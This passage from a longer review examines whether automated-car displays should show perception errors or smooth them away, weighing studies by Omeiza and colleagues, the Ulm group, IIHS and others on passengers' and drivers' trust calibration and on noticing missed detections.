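Some viewers told Colley and colleagues that the tablet version was too distracting, and one who watched the overlay on real traffic wanted little or no flicker. Kunze found that his simple symbol in the instrument cluster improved trust calibration and situation awareness, but people looked at it more often and reported more effort. A street full of flickering boxes would probably draw even more glances.

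The Ulm group replies that the flicker was intentional, meant to show how well the car recognises objects. They also prefer to draw on the windscreen, so that people can keep their eyes on the road. Viewers in their first study found such overlays less demanding than the tablet, but those overlays coloured every object perfectly and so didn't flicker. The overlay in the second study did flicker, and viewers rated the mental effort about the same with it as without it. This is weak evidence about drivers, because the viewers were watching a video of a few minutes and had no car to supervise.

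4. A tracked estimate is often closer to the truth than a single frame.

Suppose the detector finds a man crossing the road in 70% of frames, and that each frame is independent of the last. Without tracking, the screen leaves him out 30% of the time. The tracker from the dusk example, which needs two hits to start and three misses to stop, leaves him out of only about 6% of frames. The real gain is smaller because misses tend to come in runs, since a shadow that hides someone in one frame usually hides them in the next. The tracked picture is still generally the more accurate account of the street, and if the planner uses the same tracks, it also better shows what the car is responding to. In that case, showing every missed detection would make the car look less capable than it is, much as Waymo's half-drawn lidar cars might have done.

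The driver, however, can see through the windscreen that the man is there, but not how reliably the software detects him, and smoothing removes most of the evidence of that. So the strength of this premise depends on whether the display is meant to show the road or the software's reliability. To show the road, it should be as accurate as tracking can make it. But a supervising driver mainly needs to know how reliable the software is, and for that the display should reveal how often detection fails, even if it shows the road less accurately.

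5. Passengers cannot act on perception errors.

Omeiza and colleagues doubt whether passengers would want, or could use, transparency that reveals minor errors. They call this the transparency paradox, because the openness that helps an operator may only make a passenger anxious. Their own experiment gave limited support to hiding errors, since passengers did not feel significantly safer when vague announcements concealed them.

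In their statements, Waymo's designers put passengers' trust and reassurance first. In a talk published by the IIT Institute of Design, Ryan Powell said that the cornerstone of all the company's design work was whether people would get into a self-driving car, and that part of the work was fostering trust. Google Design explains that the screen drew pedestrians, cyclists and traffic cones realistically "to reassure riders that the car sees them".

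This aim differs from Lee and See's appropriate trust, although the two can coincide. If riders distrust a reliable car, reassurance brings their trust closer to the level the car's reliability justifies. But a designer who wants more people to ride has a reason to raise trust even when it is not too low. Powell also claimed openness as an aim. According to Shift Magazine (2019), he described moments when a rider looks up from a phone and wonders what the car is doing, and said that Waymo tries to be very transparent about what the car can see and what it intends to do. That rider wants to know why the car is behaving as it is, and "yielding to pedestrians" explains this better than a flickering box would.

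Waymo's newest screens also suit people who do not want to monitor anything. Waymo (2026) describes the interface in its Ojai vehicle as its first major redesign in years, made for a "lean-back" ride. The screens show trip information, music and cabin controls, and have a Calm Mode that dims them.

Research on what people want to see suggests something similar. In *I Drive — You Trust*, Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019) asked experts and ordinary users how a Level 4 or 5 car should explain its behaviour. The experts thought an environment model, a redrawn picture of the surroundings, would be enough for most people, and that trajectory planning was too complicated for them. They also thought the car should apologise for its mistakes, and that what it told people should depend on how significant the situation was. On that view, a car would acknowledge the errors that mattered but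 not mention the van's label.

In a questionnaire with 20 people, the environment model was also the favourite, ahead of text, speech, statistics, camera images and graphical sensor data. Sixteen people then rode in a driving simulator through two puzzling scenes. In one, the car slowed down in a forest because a deer was behind a tree. In the other, it stopped at a green light because an emergency vehicle might cross. After each scene, participants saw an explanatory picture with nine kinds of information and removed whatever they did not need. Wiegand and colleagues concluded that the detected objects and their predicted movements mattered most. Participants chose symbols for the sensors least often.

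These preferences support showing passengers a clean picture, but participants never had to choose between that and a picture that showed the software's errors, because the car was right in both scenes and the explanation contained no errors. Some participants also overrated automated cars. One wrote that such a car "is able to foresee dangers", a belief that a clean picture would not have corrected.

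The Ulm group replies that passengers have their own needs. Colley, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations*, assume that passengers absorbed in a book will still want an explanation of critical moments, such as when a pedestrian unexpectedly steps into the road. That is a good reason to explain those moments, but a weak reason to show every error in between. Passengers also have to decide whether to ride in the same car again, perhaps in fog, and its safety record in fog would be a much better guide than an evening of watching boxes on the screen.

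So the premise is strong for passengers but very weak for a supervising driver, who can brake, steer or look more carefully. For that driver, the choice between showing errors and smoothing them depends on four questions of fact.

### Four questions of fact

The case for showing errors depends on drivers trusting the car less where its software is weak, but not where it is strong. If a driver who sees flicker at dusk comes to trust the car less everywhere, including on the clear motorway where it works well, the display has lowered trust without calibrating it. An experiment that records only average trust cannot distinguish these outcomes.

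To notice that the car has missed the woman at the crossing, a driver has to see her in the street and then realize that she isn't on the screen. If drivers rarely make that comparison, they can learn about misses from an unfiltered display only indirectly, by seeing other objects flicker.

Drivers who notice flicker on the first day may stop noticing it after a month of commuting. That would matter little if they had by then learned where the software struggles and remembered it. But it would matter a great deal if they had learned only that nothing happens when a box disappears, or if a software update had since changed where the software struggles.

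A polished picture may make people believe that the car perceives more than it does. Lee and See cite research on displays that help people find targets, in which more realistic images increased both trust and reliance on the display's cues. If drivers respond to a car's screen in the same way, a smoothed picture can lead them to overestimate the car's perception even when every object on the screen is in the right place. If they treat the picture as decoration, smoothing does little harm, but showing them anything to learn from also does little good.

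## Does seeing errors correct trust or only lower it?

To distinguish corrected trust from lowered trust, an experiment must vary both how reliable the car is and what the screen shows. The simplest version tests two cars, one with better software, each with an unfiltered and a smoothed display. If visible errors correct trust, people with the unfiltered display will trust the better car clearly more than the worse one, while people with the smoothed display will trust the two about equally. If visible errors only lower trust, people with the unfiltered display will trust both cars less than people with the smoothed display do, and by about the same amount.

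A study can compare one car in two kinds of light instead of comparing two cars. The software in the earlier example misses ten times as many waiting pedestrians at dusk as by day. Suppose researchers ask people who have driven the car for a month how many misses they expect in the next 100 crossings in daylight, and how many in the next 100 at dusk. The answers below are invented.

| | By day | At dusk | Average distance from the truth |
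|---|---|---|---|
| True number of misses | 1 | 10 | – |
| Smoothed rendering | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Unfiltered display, if it corrects trust | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Unfiltered display, if it only lowers trust | 12 | 12 | 6.5 |

Average trust is lower with the unfiltered display whether the display corrects trust or only lowers it. Drivers whose trust it has corrected are close to the right level in both kinds of light, but drivers whose trust it has only lowered are further from that level than people who saw no errors.

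Such an experiment has to detect a difference between two differences, which, with separate groups of people, takes about four times as many participants as detecting a simple difference of the same size. The car that shows more errors also has to drive worse, because if both cars drive perfectly, people are right to trust them equally, whatever the screens show. Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires, but nobody can say whether a score of 3.4 out of 5 is too high for a car that misses one pedestrian in 100. A questionnaire can still show whether trust moves in the right direction when reliability changes, but only if the experiment varies reliability.

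No experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, who work mainly at Oxford, or by the Ulm group meets all these conditions.

### More errors, less confidence

Omeiza and colleagues came closest to varying reliability. They put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset and gave each three automated rides of about four minutes through the same virtual city. They told participants that each ride was in a different vehicle, which gave them a reason to judge each one separately. The car announced its detections aloud instead of drawing them, and explained its actions, for example that it was stopping because a cyclist had stopped in its lane.

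On the vague ride, the car called a traffic light a "traffic sign", a pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle", so its remarks could hardly be wrong. On the other two rides it named things precisely, and the researchers inserted mistakes. On the 5% ride, one of the 22 remarks was wrong, when the car took another car for a van. The researchers based that rate on published results for detectors of road users and traffic lights. On the 50% ride, 12 of the 24 remarks were wrong, a rate the researchers meant to be bad enough to affect people. For instance, the car took a pedestrian for a cyclist and announced that a green light was switched off.

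After each ride, participants rated how safe and how anxious they felt and how much they wanted to take over, on scales from 1 to 7. During the ride, they pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Ride | Wrong remarks | Safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | none apparent | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 5% | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
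| Specific, 50% | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Compared with the 5% ride, the 50% ride lowered felt safety by about one point, raised anxiety by about one point and tripled the number of button presses. All three differences were statistically significant. The wish to take over was also strongest on the 50% ride, but only the difference from the vague ride was significant.

The tests by Omeiza and colleagues do not support their abstract's claim that vague explanations which hid errors led to lower feelings of safety. The vague ride scored 0.04 points below the 5% ride, a negligible difference, and about a point above the 50% ride, and neither difference was significant. The results support only the narrower conclusion that a single harmless mistake in four minutes did no measurable damage, while a mistake in every second remark did a good deal.

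Passengers felt less safe in the car that named fewer objects correctly. Whether this made their trust better calibrated depends on what the car is supposed to be reliable at. Their response was correct if the task is naming objects, but unwarranted if the task is driving, because all three cars drove equally safely. The passengers had no way of knowing this, though. Someone who hears a car describe a green light as switched off has a fair reason to think the car will one day stop or go at the wrong moment. This reasoning was false only because of how the experiment was designed.

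The design also lacks a fourth ride. A full crossing would have included a vague car with few errors and a vague car with many, but the researchers ran only one vague ride, and they describe its error rate as zero in one place and undefined in another. Adding the missing ride would not have helped much, because with vague remarks and flawless driving, a car that misnamed half of what it detected would have sounded and driven exactly like one that misnamed almost nothing. On a real road, a driver who sees a smoothed rendering still feels the late braking and the swerves, so a fair test of smoothing needs to include them.

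Some written comments suggest that distrust can be specific. One passenger on the 50% ride wanted more control over the car "particularly at traffic lights" after hearing it misjudge whether a light was working. This passenger's trust fell where the errors were, as calibrated trust should. Other comments were about the car as a whole. Six of the 39 participants expressed distrust after the 50% ride and none after the 5% ride. On the vague ride, one passenger thought the car understood its surroundings better because it said "vehicle" rather than "van" and so was always correct.

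### Trust with the picture and without it

The Ulm group used real perception errors, a great advantage over inserted ones, but nearly all of its experiments compare a picture with no picture. In 2021 Colley and colleagues ran two such experiments online. In one, 32 people watched 50-second clips of a simulated ride with an overlay, on the windscreen or a tablet, that coloured every object perfectly. In the other, 41 people watched a video of a real drive of about three and a half minutes through the centre of Ulm, with and without an overlay from a real network, including its wrong labels and flicker.

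In 2024, Jansen and colleagues followed this up by showing 76 people in the United States footage of a real drive from an earlier Ulm study, with and without detections, predictions and the car's planned path drawn on it. They then asked 22 people in Ulm for videos of traffic that would challenge an automated car, such as a busy junction, and showed each person their own video with and without an overlay of detections and predictions about pedestrians. The 2021 and 2024 studies used different questionnaires, so the trust scores are comparable only within a row.

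| Experiment | People | Trust without overlay | Trust with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colley and colleagues, simulated ride, perfect overlay on the windscreen | 32 | 4.29 | 5.17 |
| Colley and colleagues, real drive, real errors | 41 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Jansen and colleagues, real drive supplied by the researchers | 76 | 3.07 | 3.22 |
| Jansen and colleagues, participants' own videos | 22 | 3.11 | 3.09 |

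The perfect overlay raised trust by almost 0.9 points, a difference that narrowly missed significance, and the imperfect ones did not change it. Viewers may have responded to the quality of the perception, but the two 2021 experiments also differed in their participants, the length of the clips and how busy the street was, and one used animation. Any of these differences could have produced the gap.

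An unchanged average can also hide large changes in both directions. One of the 41 viewers of the real drive wrote that the overlay had revealed how poor the recognition still was, and that without it they had trusted the car too much. If that person's trust fell and the average did not change, other people's trust must have risen. In the 2024 study, one viewer felt throughout that the car was about to hit someone, while another trusted it a lot more after seeing how it interpreted the street. An overlay could correct trust, by making overconfident viewers more careful and nervous viewers more confident, or it could do the reverse, and the average could stay at 3.3 either way. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to know how far each person's trust was from the right level at the start.

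Plain video is also the wrong comparison for a carmaker, who has to choose between an unfiltered display and a smoothed one. Without an overlay, people can't see what the car perceives. Even a flickering overlay shows that the software has found most of the cars and pedestrians, which may reassure people more than the errors worry them. A viewer of the perfect overlay in 2021 felt safer and more in control with it, and reported having been on the alert at every encounter without it. That is an improvement for a passenger, but it would count against the display for a supervising driver, who is supposed to be on the alert at every encounter.

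Two other Ulm studies varied what the picture contained. In 2022 Colley and colleagues randomly assigned 216 people to eight versions of one real drive, covering every combination of showing or leaving out the detected objects, the predicted movements of other road users and the car's planned path. The car's reliability was the same in all eight versions. According to Jansen and colleagues' summary of the results, the only effect on trust was that showing the planned path lowered it.

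A year later the planned path had the opposite effect. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, first tested ways of drawing uncertain paths with 280 people, then showed 238 others a real drive in a prototype. Drawing the planned path raised trust, and drawing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer. The researchers had added the paths to the 2022 video by hand, whereas the prototype's paths came from working prediction and planning software. The computed paths may have matched the car's movements better, which would make both changes in trust reasonable, but no one has tested this explanation. Neither study varied how well the car drove, so we can't tell whether the rise in 2023 was a correction or overtrust, or whether the fall in 2022 was a correction or undue distrust.

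### Three days of visible errors

If seeing errors on the screen steadily lowered trust, trust should fall further with more exposure. In the 2025 study, Jansen and colleagues asked 50 people in the United States to watch videos of an automated commute through Ulm every morning and evening for three days. Each eight-minute video covered the same 2.5 km, in the opposite direction in the evening. An overlay coloured vehicles, people and signs, and icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether the software expected them to cross.

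Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from 0.94 on the first day to 1.60 on the third. Mental workload did not change. So three days of visible errors did not lower trust, at least among people who only had to watch.

The researchers interpret the rise as an effect of repeatedly seeing the software's uncertainty, and they suggest that the overlay can bring expectations closer to what the cars can do. But no group watched the same videos without an overlay, and the researchers do not list this among the study's limitations. Trust may have risen because people knew the route by the third day, or because nothing went wrong. Jansen and colleagues mention a simulator study by Large and colleagues in which trust stayed level over five days of automated driving without such an overlay. This hints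 that familiarity alone isn't always enough to raise trust, but riding in a simulator is quite different from watching videos at home.

Six uneventful rides are weak evidence of reliability. The videos cover 15 km in total, and a car that failed dangerously once every 5 km on average, an appalling rate, would still have about a 5% chance of completing that distance without a failure. Someone whose trust rises by half a point on a five-point scale after watching them is probably responding more to comfort than to information.

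The written comments do not match the rising scores. Half of the participants (25) left comments, and 10 of them described errors that undermined their trust. The software had labelled a statue as a person, missed several people at a bus stop and recognised a man on a moped only at the last moment. Nine commenters complained of clutter or flicker, and one of them reported headaches. The researchers point out that people who volunteer comments are probably more interested in the subject than the rest. Errors may also slow a rise in trust without stopping it.

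Those complaints came despite some filtering. The pedestrian software sometimes returned several implausible figures for one person, which had made overlays flicker in earlier work, so Jansen and colleagues removed any box that overlapped another by 95%, a milder filter than detection pipelines ordinarily use. Without it, the display would presumably have flickered more, so the study probably understates how irritating an unfiltered picture would be.

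The study also includes an unplanned test of whether trust follows accuracy. Several participants noticed that the software struggled after dark. One wrote that it had mistaken many lights for signs, another that it missed a large share of the lights, people and bicycles. Yet trust was slightly higher on evening rides than on morning ones, at 3.73 against 3.69, and participants also thought the car made fewer unsafe judgements in the evening. If the overlay calibrated trust, the evening score should have been lower.

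This comparison comes closer to the question than any other in the study, and trust did not follow the apparent fall in accuracy. It is not a clean test, though, because the gap in trust is tiny and the evening video always came after the morning one. Jansen and colleagues also did not report how accurate the software was at each time of day, so the belief that it did worse in the evening rests on a few comments.

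### Ratings of what the car can detect

In the Ulm questionnaires, participants rate from 1 (total disagreement) to 7 (total agreement) whether the car recognises all vehicles perfectly in every situation. They do the same for pedestrians and signposts. No detector is this reliable, so a well-informed viewer should choose a number near 1.

After watching real errors in the 2025 study, participants rated the car's recognition of vehicles at an average of 5.68 in the morning and 5.84 in the evening. Before the first ride, the same people had rated their confidence that automated cars can detect everything relevant at 5.0 out of 10, near the middle of that scale. That earlier question was about automated cars in general rather than the car in the video, but watching perception errors for 48 minutes does not seem to have persuaded people that the car's perception was imperfect. In the 2024 study,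 the 76 people who watched the supplied drive rated pedestrian recognition at 5.01 without the overlay and 4.83 with it, which is no real change.

People may treat the item as a general rating out of seven and pay little attention to the word "perfectly". Even so, these are good ratings for software whose misses and wrong labels were on the screen. Colley and colleagues concluded from their 2022 results that people overtrust automated cars, and these scores suggest the same.

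The clearest sign of a correction comes from the 22 people who rated their own videos. Their rating of signpost recognition fell from 5.14 without the overlay to 3.68 with it, or from agreement to mild disagreement. Several had noticed signs that the software left unmarked or marked as pedestrians. Their general trust hardly changed, so they seem to have lowered their opinion of one ability without losing trust in the car, which is what supporters of visible errors hope for.

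This evidence is fragile, though. Jansen and colleagues compared the two versions on 20 measures, so about one significant result would be expected by chance. The signpost result had a p-value of 0.007, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur in only 0.7% of experiments if the overlay had no effect. Multiplying by 20 to allow for the other comparisons gives 0.14, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Participants also rated the car's steering higher with the overlay (5.73 against 5.23), although the overlay contained no information about steering and about a third of the videos were from a pedestrian's point of view. The signpost rating could likewise have fallen for reasons unrelated to what the overlay showed.

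The pedestrian rating in the same experiment stayed at 4.73, although viewers had complained about false pedestrians in shop windows, on bus advertisements and among construction posts, and one called their number shocking. Perhaps they reasoned that a car that detects pedestrians everywhere won't miss a real one. An overlay full of false pedestrians may well encourage that reasoning, but it is unreliable because a detector can produce false detections and misses in the same scene.

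Ratings of the car's abilities can also fall for reasons that have little to do with its errors. In 2022 Colley and colleagues found that people who disliked the picture also rated the car's abilities lower, and that predictions of other road users' movements were rated worst. Combining several layers of information generally lowered the ratings, and people who saw some of the combinations rated even pedestrian recognition lower than people who saw no picture. In the 2021 experiment with the real drive, however, the overlay showed only detections, and viewers rated every recognition ability higher with it than without it.

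So a viewer treats the quality of the picture as a sign of the quality of the car. That is sound when the fault on the screen is also a fault in the driving software, such as a missed pedestrian, but not when the fault is only in the drawing, such as a cluttered layout or a path that a researcher inserted by hand. Designers know that people make this inference. Colley and colleagues ruled out blur for drawing uncertain paths because viewers might take it for an immature picture. A clean drawing could likewise raise ratings of software that has not improved. The Ulm results cannot show how often the inference is right, because the researchers added every overlay except the prototype's to video of a completed drive, which nothing the software missed could have changed.

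### From passengers to supervising drivers

All the participants were passengers, or imagined that they were, so none of them had to catch an error. Jansen and colleagues left Level 3 out of their 2025 study because they wanted to know how people feel in a car they cannot control. Omeiza and colleagues gave participants a steering wheel and pedals but did not let them take over.

The viewers could give the picture their full attention. In 2021 Colley and colleagues told viewers to follow the detections closely and then assess them, which a driver who must watch the road cannot do. The Ulm overlays also lay directly on the objects in the windscreen view, so a red patch on a bin was hard to overlook. Production cars use a separate screen, like the tablet in the 2021 simulation, which was more demanding and with which people also trusted the car less. The viewers were therefore better placed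 than a driver to learn from errors. If their trust barely changed with the software's accuracy, a driver who glances at a screen now and then will probably do no better from the picture alone.

However, a driver is responsible for the car, and so has a stronger reason to remember that it failed to detect a cyclist than someone paid to watch a video. The driver also feels the car brake late or drift, and can connect this with what was on the screen a moment before. Over a year of commuting, a driver may go through the same junction hundreds of times, in rain and in low sun. No experiment from Oxford or Ulm tested this kind of learning, which could be much better than the results from six rides on a monitor suggest.

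The rides were also calm, but drivers most need calibrated trust when something is going wrong. Jansen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ha and co-workers in which people trusted the car most when it gave a detailed explanation in low-risk situations, but when it gave none in high-risk ones. Colley and colleagues cite a study by Kraus and co-workers in which openness about the system prevented trust from falling after a malfunction. That would be a good result if people had already allowed for malfunctions, but not if the explanations merely soothed them, because trust ought to fall after an unexpected malfunction.

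Questionnaires about feelings are also a poor guide to what a driver would do. In the experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, increasing errors from 5% to 50% clearly raised anxiety, but the rise in the wish to take over could easily have been due to chance. A supervising driver who becomes more anxious but no quicker to brake is worse off. To find out whether a display helps, researchers would have to record where drivers look, how soon they brake when the car fails, and whether they hand over control on roads where the software is weak.

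The habit of judging a car by the picture on its screen probably does carry over from passengers to drivers, since people can do it without driving or being responsible for the car. Average trust scores carry over least, because the same reaction can be bad for a passenger and useful for a driver. One passenger on the 50% ride wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to make sure that the car was deciding correctly. Having to do that spoils a robotaxi ride, but it is the driver's job in a Level 2 car.

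## Do drivers notice what the car has missed?

A miss is the hardest perception error to show on a screen because there is nothing to draw. If the software misses a woman at a crossing, the driver can learn this from the screen only by looking at the spot where she should appear and noticing that she isn't there.

After noticing that something is missing from the screen, the driver has to judge whether it matters. It may not, because screens leave out some things that the car does respond to, as Tesla's once did with speed bumps. A driver who correctly concludes that the car may not brake for a pedestrian still has to take over in time if the pedestrian steps out. Most experiments measure only one or two of these steps (noticing, judging and taking over), and a driver who succeeds at one may fail at the next. Drivers can also brake without relying on the screen, because they see someone walking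 into the road.

### What a look at the screen costs

During a one-second look at the screen, a car travels about 14 metres at 50 km/h, the same distance as during Reality View's lag, and about 28 metres at 100 km/h. Suppose the woman steps out 35 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The driver takes one second to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver who is watching the road stops after about 28 metres, 7 metres short of her. A driver who looks down for a second just as she steps out doesn't see her until the car is 21 metres away, and hits her at about 35 km/h.

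One second is probably optimistic, because comparing a busy junction with a picture of it takes several looks back and forth. The driver has to remember where everyone was while people keep moving. If the picture also lags, someone who seems to be missing from it may just not have appeared yet.

To see how the driver benefits, suppose 1,000 pedestrians are waiting at crossings at dusk. The software misses 100 of them, as in the earlier example, and an attentive driver overlooks 50 (an invented figure). If the two failures are independent, they combine as follows.

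| | Software detects the pedestrian | Software misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sees the pedestrian | 855 | 95 |
| Driver overlooks the pedestrian | 45 | 5 |

The screen can immediately help the driver with the 45 people whom only the software has detected, and a smoothed rendering does this about as well as an unfiltered display. It cannot help with the 5 whom both the driver and the software have missed, a number that would be higher in practice because a dark coat hides people from eyes and cameras alike. The driver can learn about the car's misses only from the 95 people whom the driver has seen and the software has not. The driver can get ready to brake for these people without the screen, so noticing that they are missing from it helps later, at other crossings, if the driver has learned to expect less of the car at dusk.

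Learning this way would be slow. A commuter who passes five waiting pedestrians a week at dusk would encounter one miss every two weeks on average. If the commuter compares the road with the screen for one pedestrian in ten, they would notice a miss about once every 20 weeks. But drivers have few other ways to find out about misses, because so many are harmless.

### Can people read an empty space?

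The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, tested how well people notice and judge what a production car's display shows. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation* (2020), Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues showed 80 people videos recorded from the driver's viewpoint in a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. The instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel, showed the status of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centering, which steers. After each video, the researchers asked what the features had been doing and, if one was inactive, why. Half of the participants had first received a brief introduction to the icons. The researchers also compared a simple display layout with a complex one.

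According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), almost everyone could tell when the cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead or adjusted the car's speed. Most people struggled when the system had not detected a vehicle ahead because the vehicle was still out of range. Neither the training nor the layout affected whether people recognised this situation or understood why it happened.

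Training did help with lane centering. Most untrained people had trouble identifying when it was inactive, while many trained people identified this correctly, although they often could not explain why it had stopped. Inactive lane centering and a missed vehicle both appear on the display as something missing, yet training helped only with the first. This may be because a marked road always has lane lines, so their absence from the display has a fairly definite meaning. A display with no vehicle on it looks the same whether the road ahead is empty or the system has missed a vehicle. Explaining the icons cannot remove that ambiguity, so the driver has to look at the road to resolve it.

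The study probably overestimates how well drivers notice what the car has missed, because the researchers asked about the system's status after every video and nobody asks a driver on the road. But it may underestimate owners, because they see the same display for years and some will work out what an empty space can mean. The participants only watched videos, so the study doesn't show whether they would have braked in time.

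Other research on training is more encouraging. Pradhan, Hungund and colleagues (2022) trained people to use adaptive cruise control and then questioned them during simulated drives. The trained drivers knew more about the system and were more aware of its current state than an untrained group. But a driver can know what state the system is in without knowing which road users it has missed.

IIHS suggests that manufacturers could add sounds, although drivers often find these annoying, or make the visual signals more obvious. That could work when a vehicle ahead disappears over the crest of a hill, because the software was tracking it and can detect that it has lost it. It cannot work for the woman at the crossing, because the software missed her and has no record that could trigger an alert.

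### Marks on the windscreen

A windscreen overlay like the Ulm group's makes it much easier to compare what the car has detected with the road itself, because the driver doesn't need to find the matching spot in a picture. But the marks draw attention to the objects that have them, and a person the car has missed has no mark.

Much of the evidence in favour of overlays is about objects that the overlay marks. Inattentional blindness is the tendency to overlook something in plain view while attending to something else. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), an on-road study, cites two experiments in which boxes around hazards, such as pedestrians or a braking car, made drivers less likely to overlook them. It also cites an experiment in which drivers were more likely to hit the car in front when the display was in the middle of the windscreen. According to a report for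 the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, head-up displays may shorten the time drivers need to read information, but drivers may fixate on them and miss events on the road.

In *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) highlighted road users for 20 people in a driving simulator. The effect on people's awareness of an object depended on what it was, where it was and how heavy the traffic was.

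Aviation research comes closer to the problem of missed objects. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of head-up displays in aircraft. Symbols that lined up with the outside world helped pilots, but pilots were worse at detecting outside events that the symbols did not depict. The paper also cites work by Yeh and Wickens in which headset cues made soldiers less likely to detect dangerous targets that had no cue. A driver with an overlay could likewise miss an unmarked pedestrian, although a pilot's view is usually much emptier than a city street.

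Warden and colleagues then ran their own experiment on what people do when a display is wrong. In it, 56 psychology students wore an augmented-reality headset and searched a room containing 48 small models made of coloured blocks. Before each search they had five seconds to study a picture of the target. They then searched with no aid or with one of three: an arrow that pointed towards the target, a small map marking the target's position, or an icon that kept the target's picture in view. For half of the participants the aids were always right. The researchers warned the other half that the aids might be wrong, and in one trial in six they were. In those trials a lookalike had replaced the target, the arrow and the map led to the lookalike, and the correct response was to report that the target was absent.

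When the arrow was right, people answered correctly in 89% of trials, compared with 65% with no aid. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 13%. The icon helped less when the target was there, at 80%, but accuracy fell only to 43% when it was not. The researchers suggest that people with the icon compared the object in front of them with the picture more thoroughly, while people with the arrow often accepted whatever it pointed to.

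With one arrow in six wrong, overall accuracy still works out at about 76%, compared with 65% without the arrow. But people did much worse with a wrong arrow than with no aid, and most of the harm from automated driving comes from the rare cases in which the software is wrong. People who resisted a wrong arrow took about 41 seconds to answer, compared with 11 seconds for those who followed it. They spent part of that time searching a large room to make sure the target was not there, so a driver should be quicker, but a driver has perhaps a second or two to work out that something is missing.

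The wrong arrow was more like a false detection than a miss, since it sent people to an object that was not the target. On the road, this would be like a "person" box around the recycling bin that draws the driver's eyes away from the woman beside it. The 13% figure also comes from only 56 trials, two for each of 28 people. The habit of accepting a mark without checking the scene probably does carry over to driving, since participants did this even after a warning and with no danger to distract them.

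In the research that Warden and colleagues review, false alarms also affect people's trust in automation more than misses do. If drivers are the same, they will learn much more from an unfiltered display about false detections, which are visible, than about misses, which are usually more dangerous for pedestrians.

### Taking over when the car fails

For *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022), researchers at the Technical University of Munich put 52 people in a simulator for a partially automated drive through a city. One group had a windscreen overlay and the other had a baseline display. The car malfunctioned twice without asking the driver to take over, once in its steering and once in its control of speed or distance.

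The group with the overlay took over significantly sooner and had fewer crashes. Among the drivers who avoided a crash, those with the overlay handled the car no better than the others, so the benefit came from reacting earlier. Many drivers in both groups still crashed, and the researchers concluded that partially automated city driving needs a fallback other than the driver.

Takeover time includes noticing and judging, so a shorter time does not show which of them the overlay improved. Perhaps people saw that something was wrong with the marks on the road and prepared to act. Or they may have been looking at the road more, since the overlay group spent a smaller share of their time looking at the instrument cluster. If that was the reason, a windscreen display that showed only the car's speed might have worked nearly as well. A third group with such a display would have helped separate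 the two explanations.

People also trusted the system more with the overlay, although the car malfunctioned in the same ways for both groups. They still took over sooner when it failed, so higher trust scores don't always mean worse supervision. Without the takeover times, their higher trust might have looked like overtrust in a car that failed twice in one drive.

### Checking the picture against the road

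All of this assumes that the driver can see the road. In fog, the driver may not be able to tell whether a gap in the picture is a miss. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022) studied this situation with 28 people in a simulator in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*. The simulated Level 4 car normally travelled at 100 km/h on a country road with 50 metres of visibility, and it overtook a slower vehicle four times. Its radar could detect traffic through the fog, and the car could always abandon the manoeuvre safely. Drivers who disagreed with the overtaking could cancel it by pressing the brake.

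Only some participants had a bird's-eye view on the centre display, which showed the course of the road and any oncoming vehicles. Only some encountered oncoming traffic. Drivers with both the view and the traffic could see a vehicle on the display and confirm that the display was right when the vehicle emerged from the fog. For drivers with the view but no traffic, the display correctly showed an empty lane, but they had no way of checking it.

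People who could check the display trusted the car more, felt less conflict with it and cancelled the overtaking less often. People who had the display but could not check it rated the car worse on trust and conflict than people with no display. Jansen and colleagues take this to mean that information people cannot compare with the real world does not help build trust.

The drivers who could not check had good reason to be uneasy. In fog, an empty lane on the display may mean that the road is clear or that the software has missed a lorry, and they had nothing to help them tell which. At 100 km/h a car covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so they had little time to wait and see for themselves.

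Drivers who could check the display had less reason to trust it than it seems. The display had already shown every vehicle that came out of the fog, so each check confirmed a correct detection. A car that correctly displayed nine oncoming vehicles and missed the tenth would earn the same trust until the tenth appeared. To catch that miss, the driver would have to notice a vehicle emerging from the fog that the display had not shown, and by then it would be 50 metres away or less.

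Woide and colleagues wanted to stop people from intervening when the car could manage on its own, so their experiment measured people's judgements, and whether they acted on them, in situations where the right decision was to leave the car alone. A supervising driver also has to recognise when to intervene, but the display never made a mistake that would have tested this. Each group had only seven people, so the finding that a display drivers can't check is worse than no display needs to be replicated.

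Eye tracking could show whether drivers notice a miss, so researchers wouldn't have to ask them. Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, recorded eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance while people rode in a simulated Level 3 car and played Tetris on a tablet. Each person took two drives of about 15 minutes. On one, the car made four correct takeover requests. On the other, the second request was a false alarm, and the car made no request at the third event, where the driver needed to take over. Equipment faults reduced the sample from 67 people to 44.

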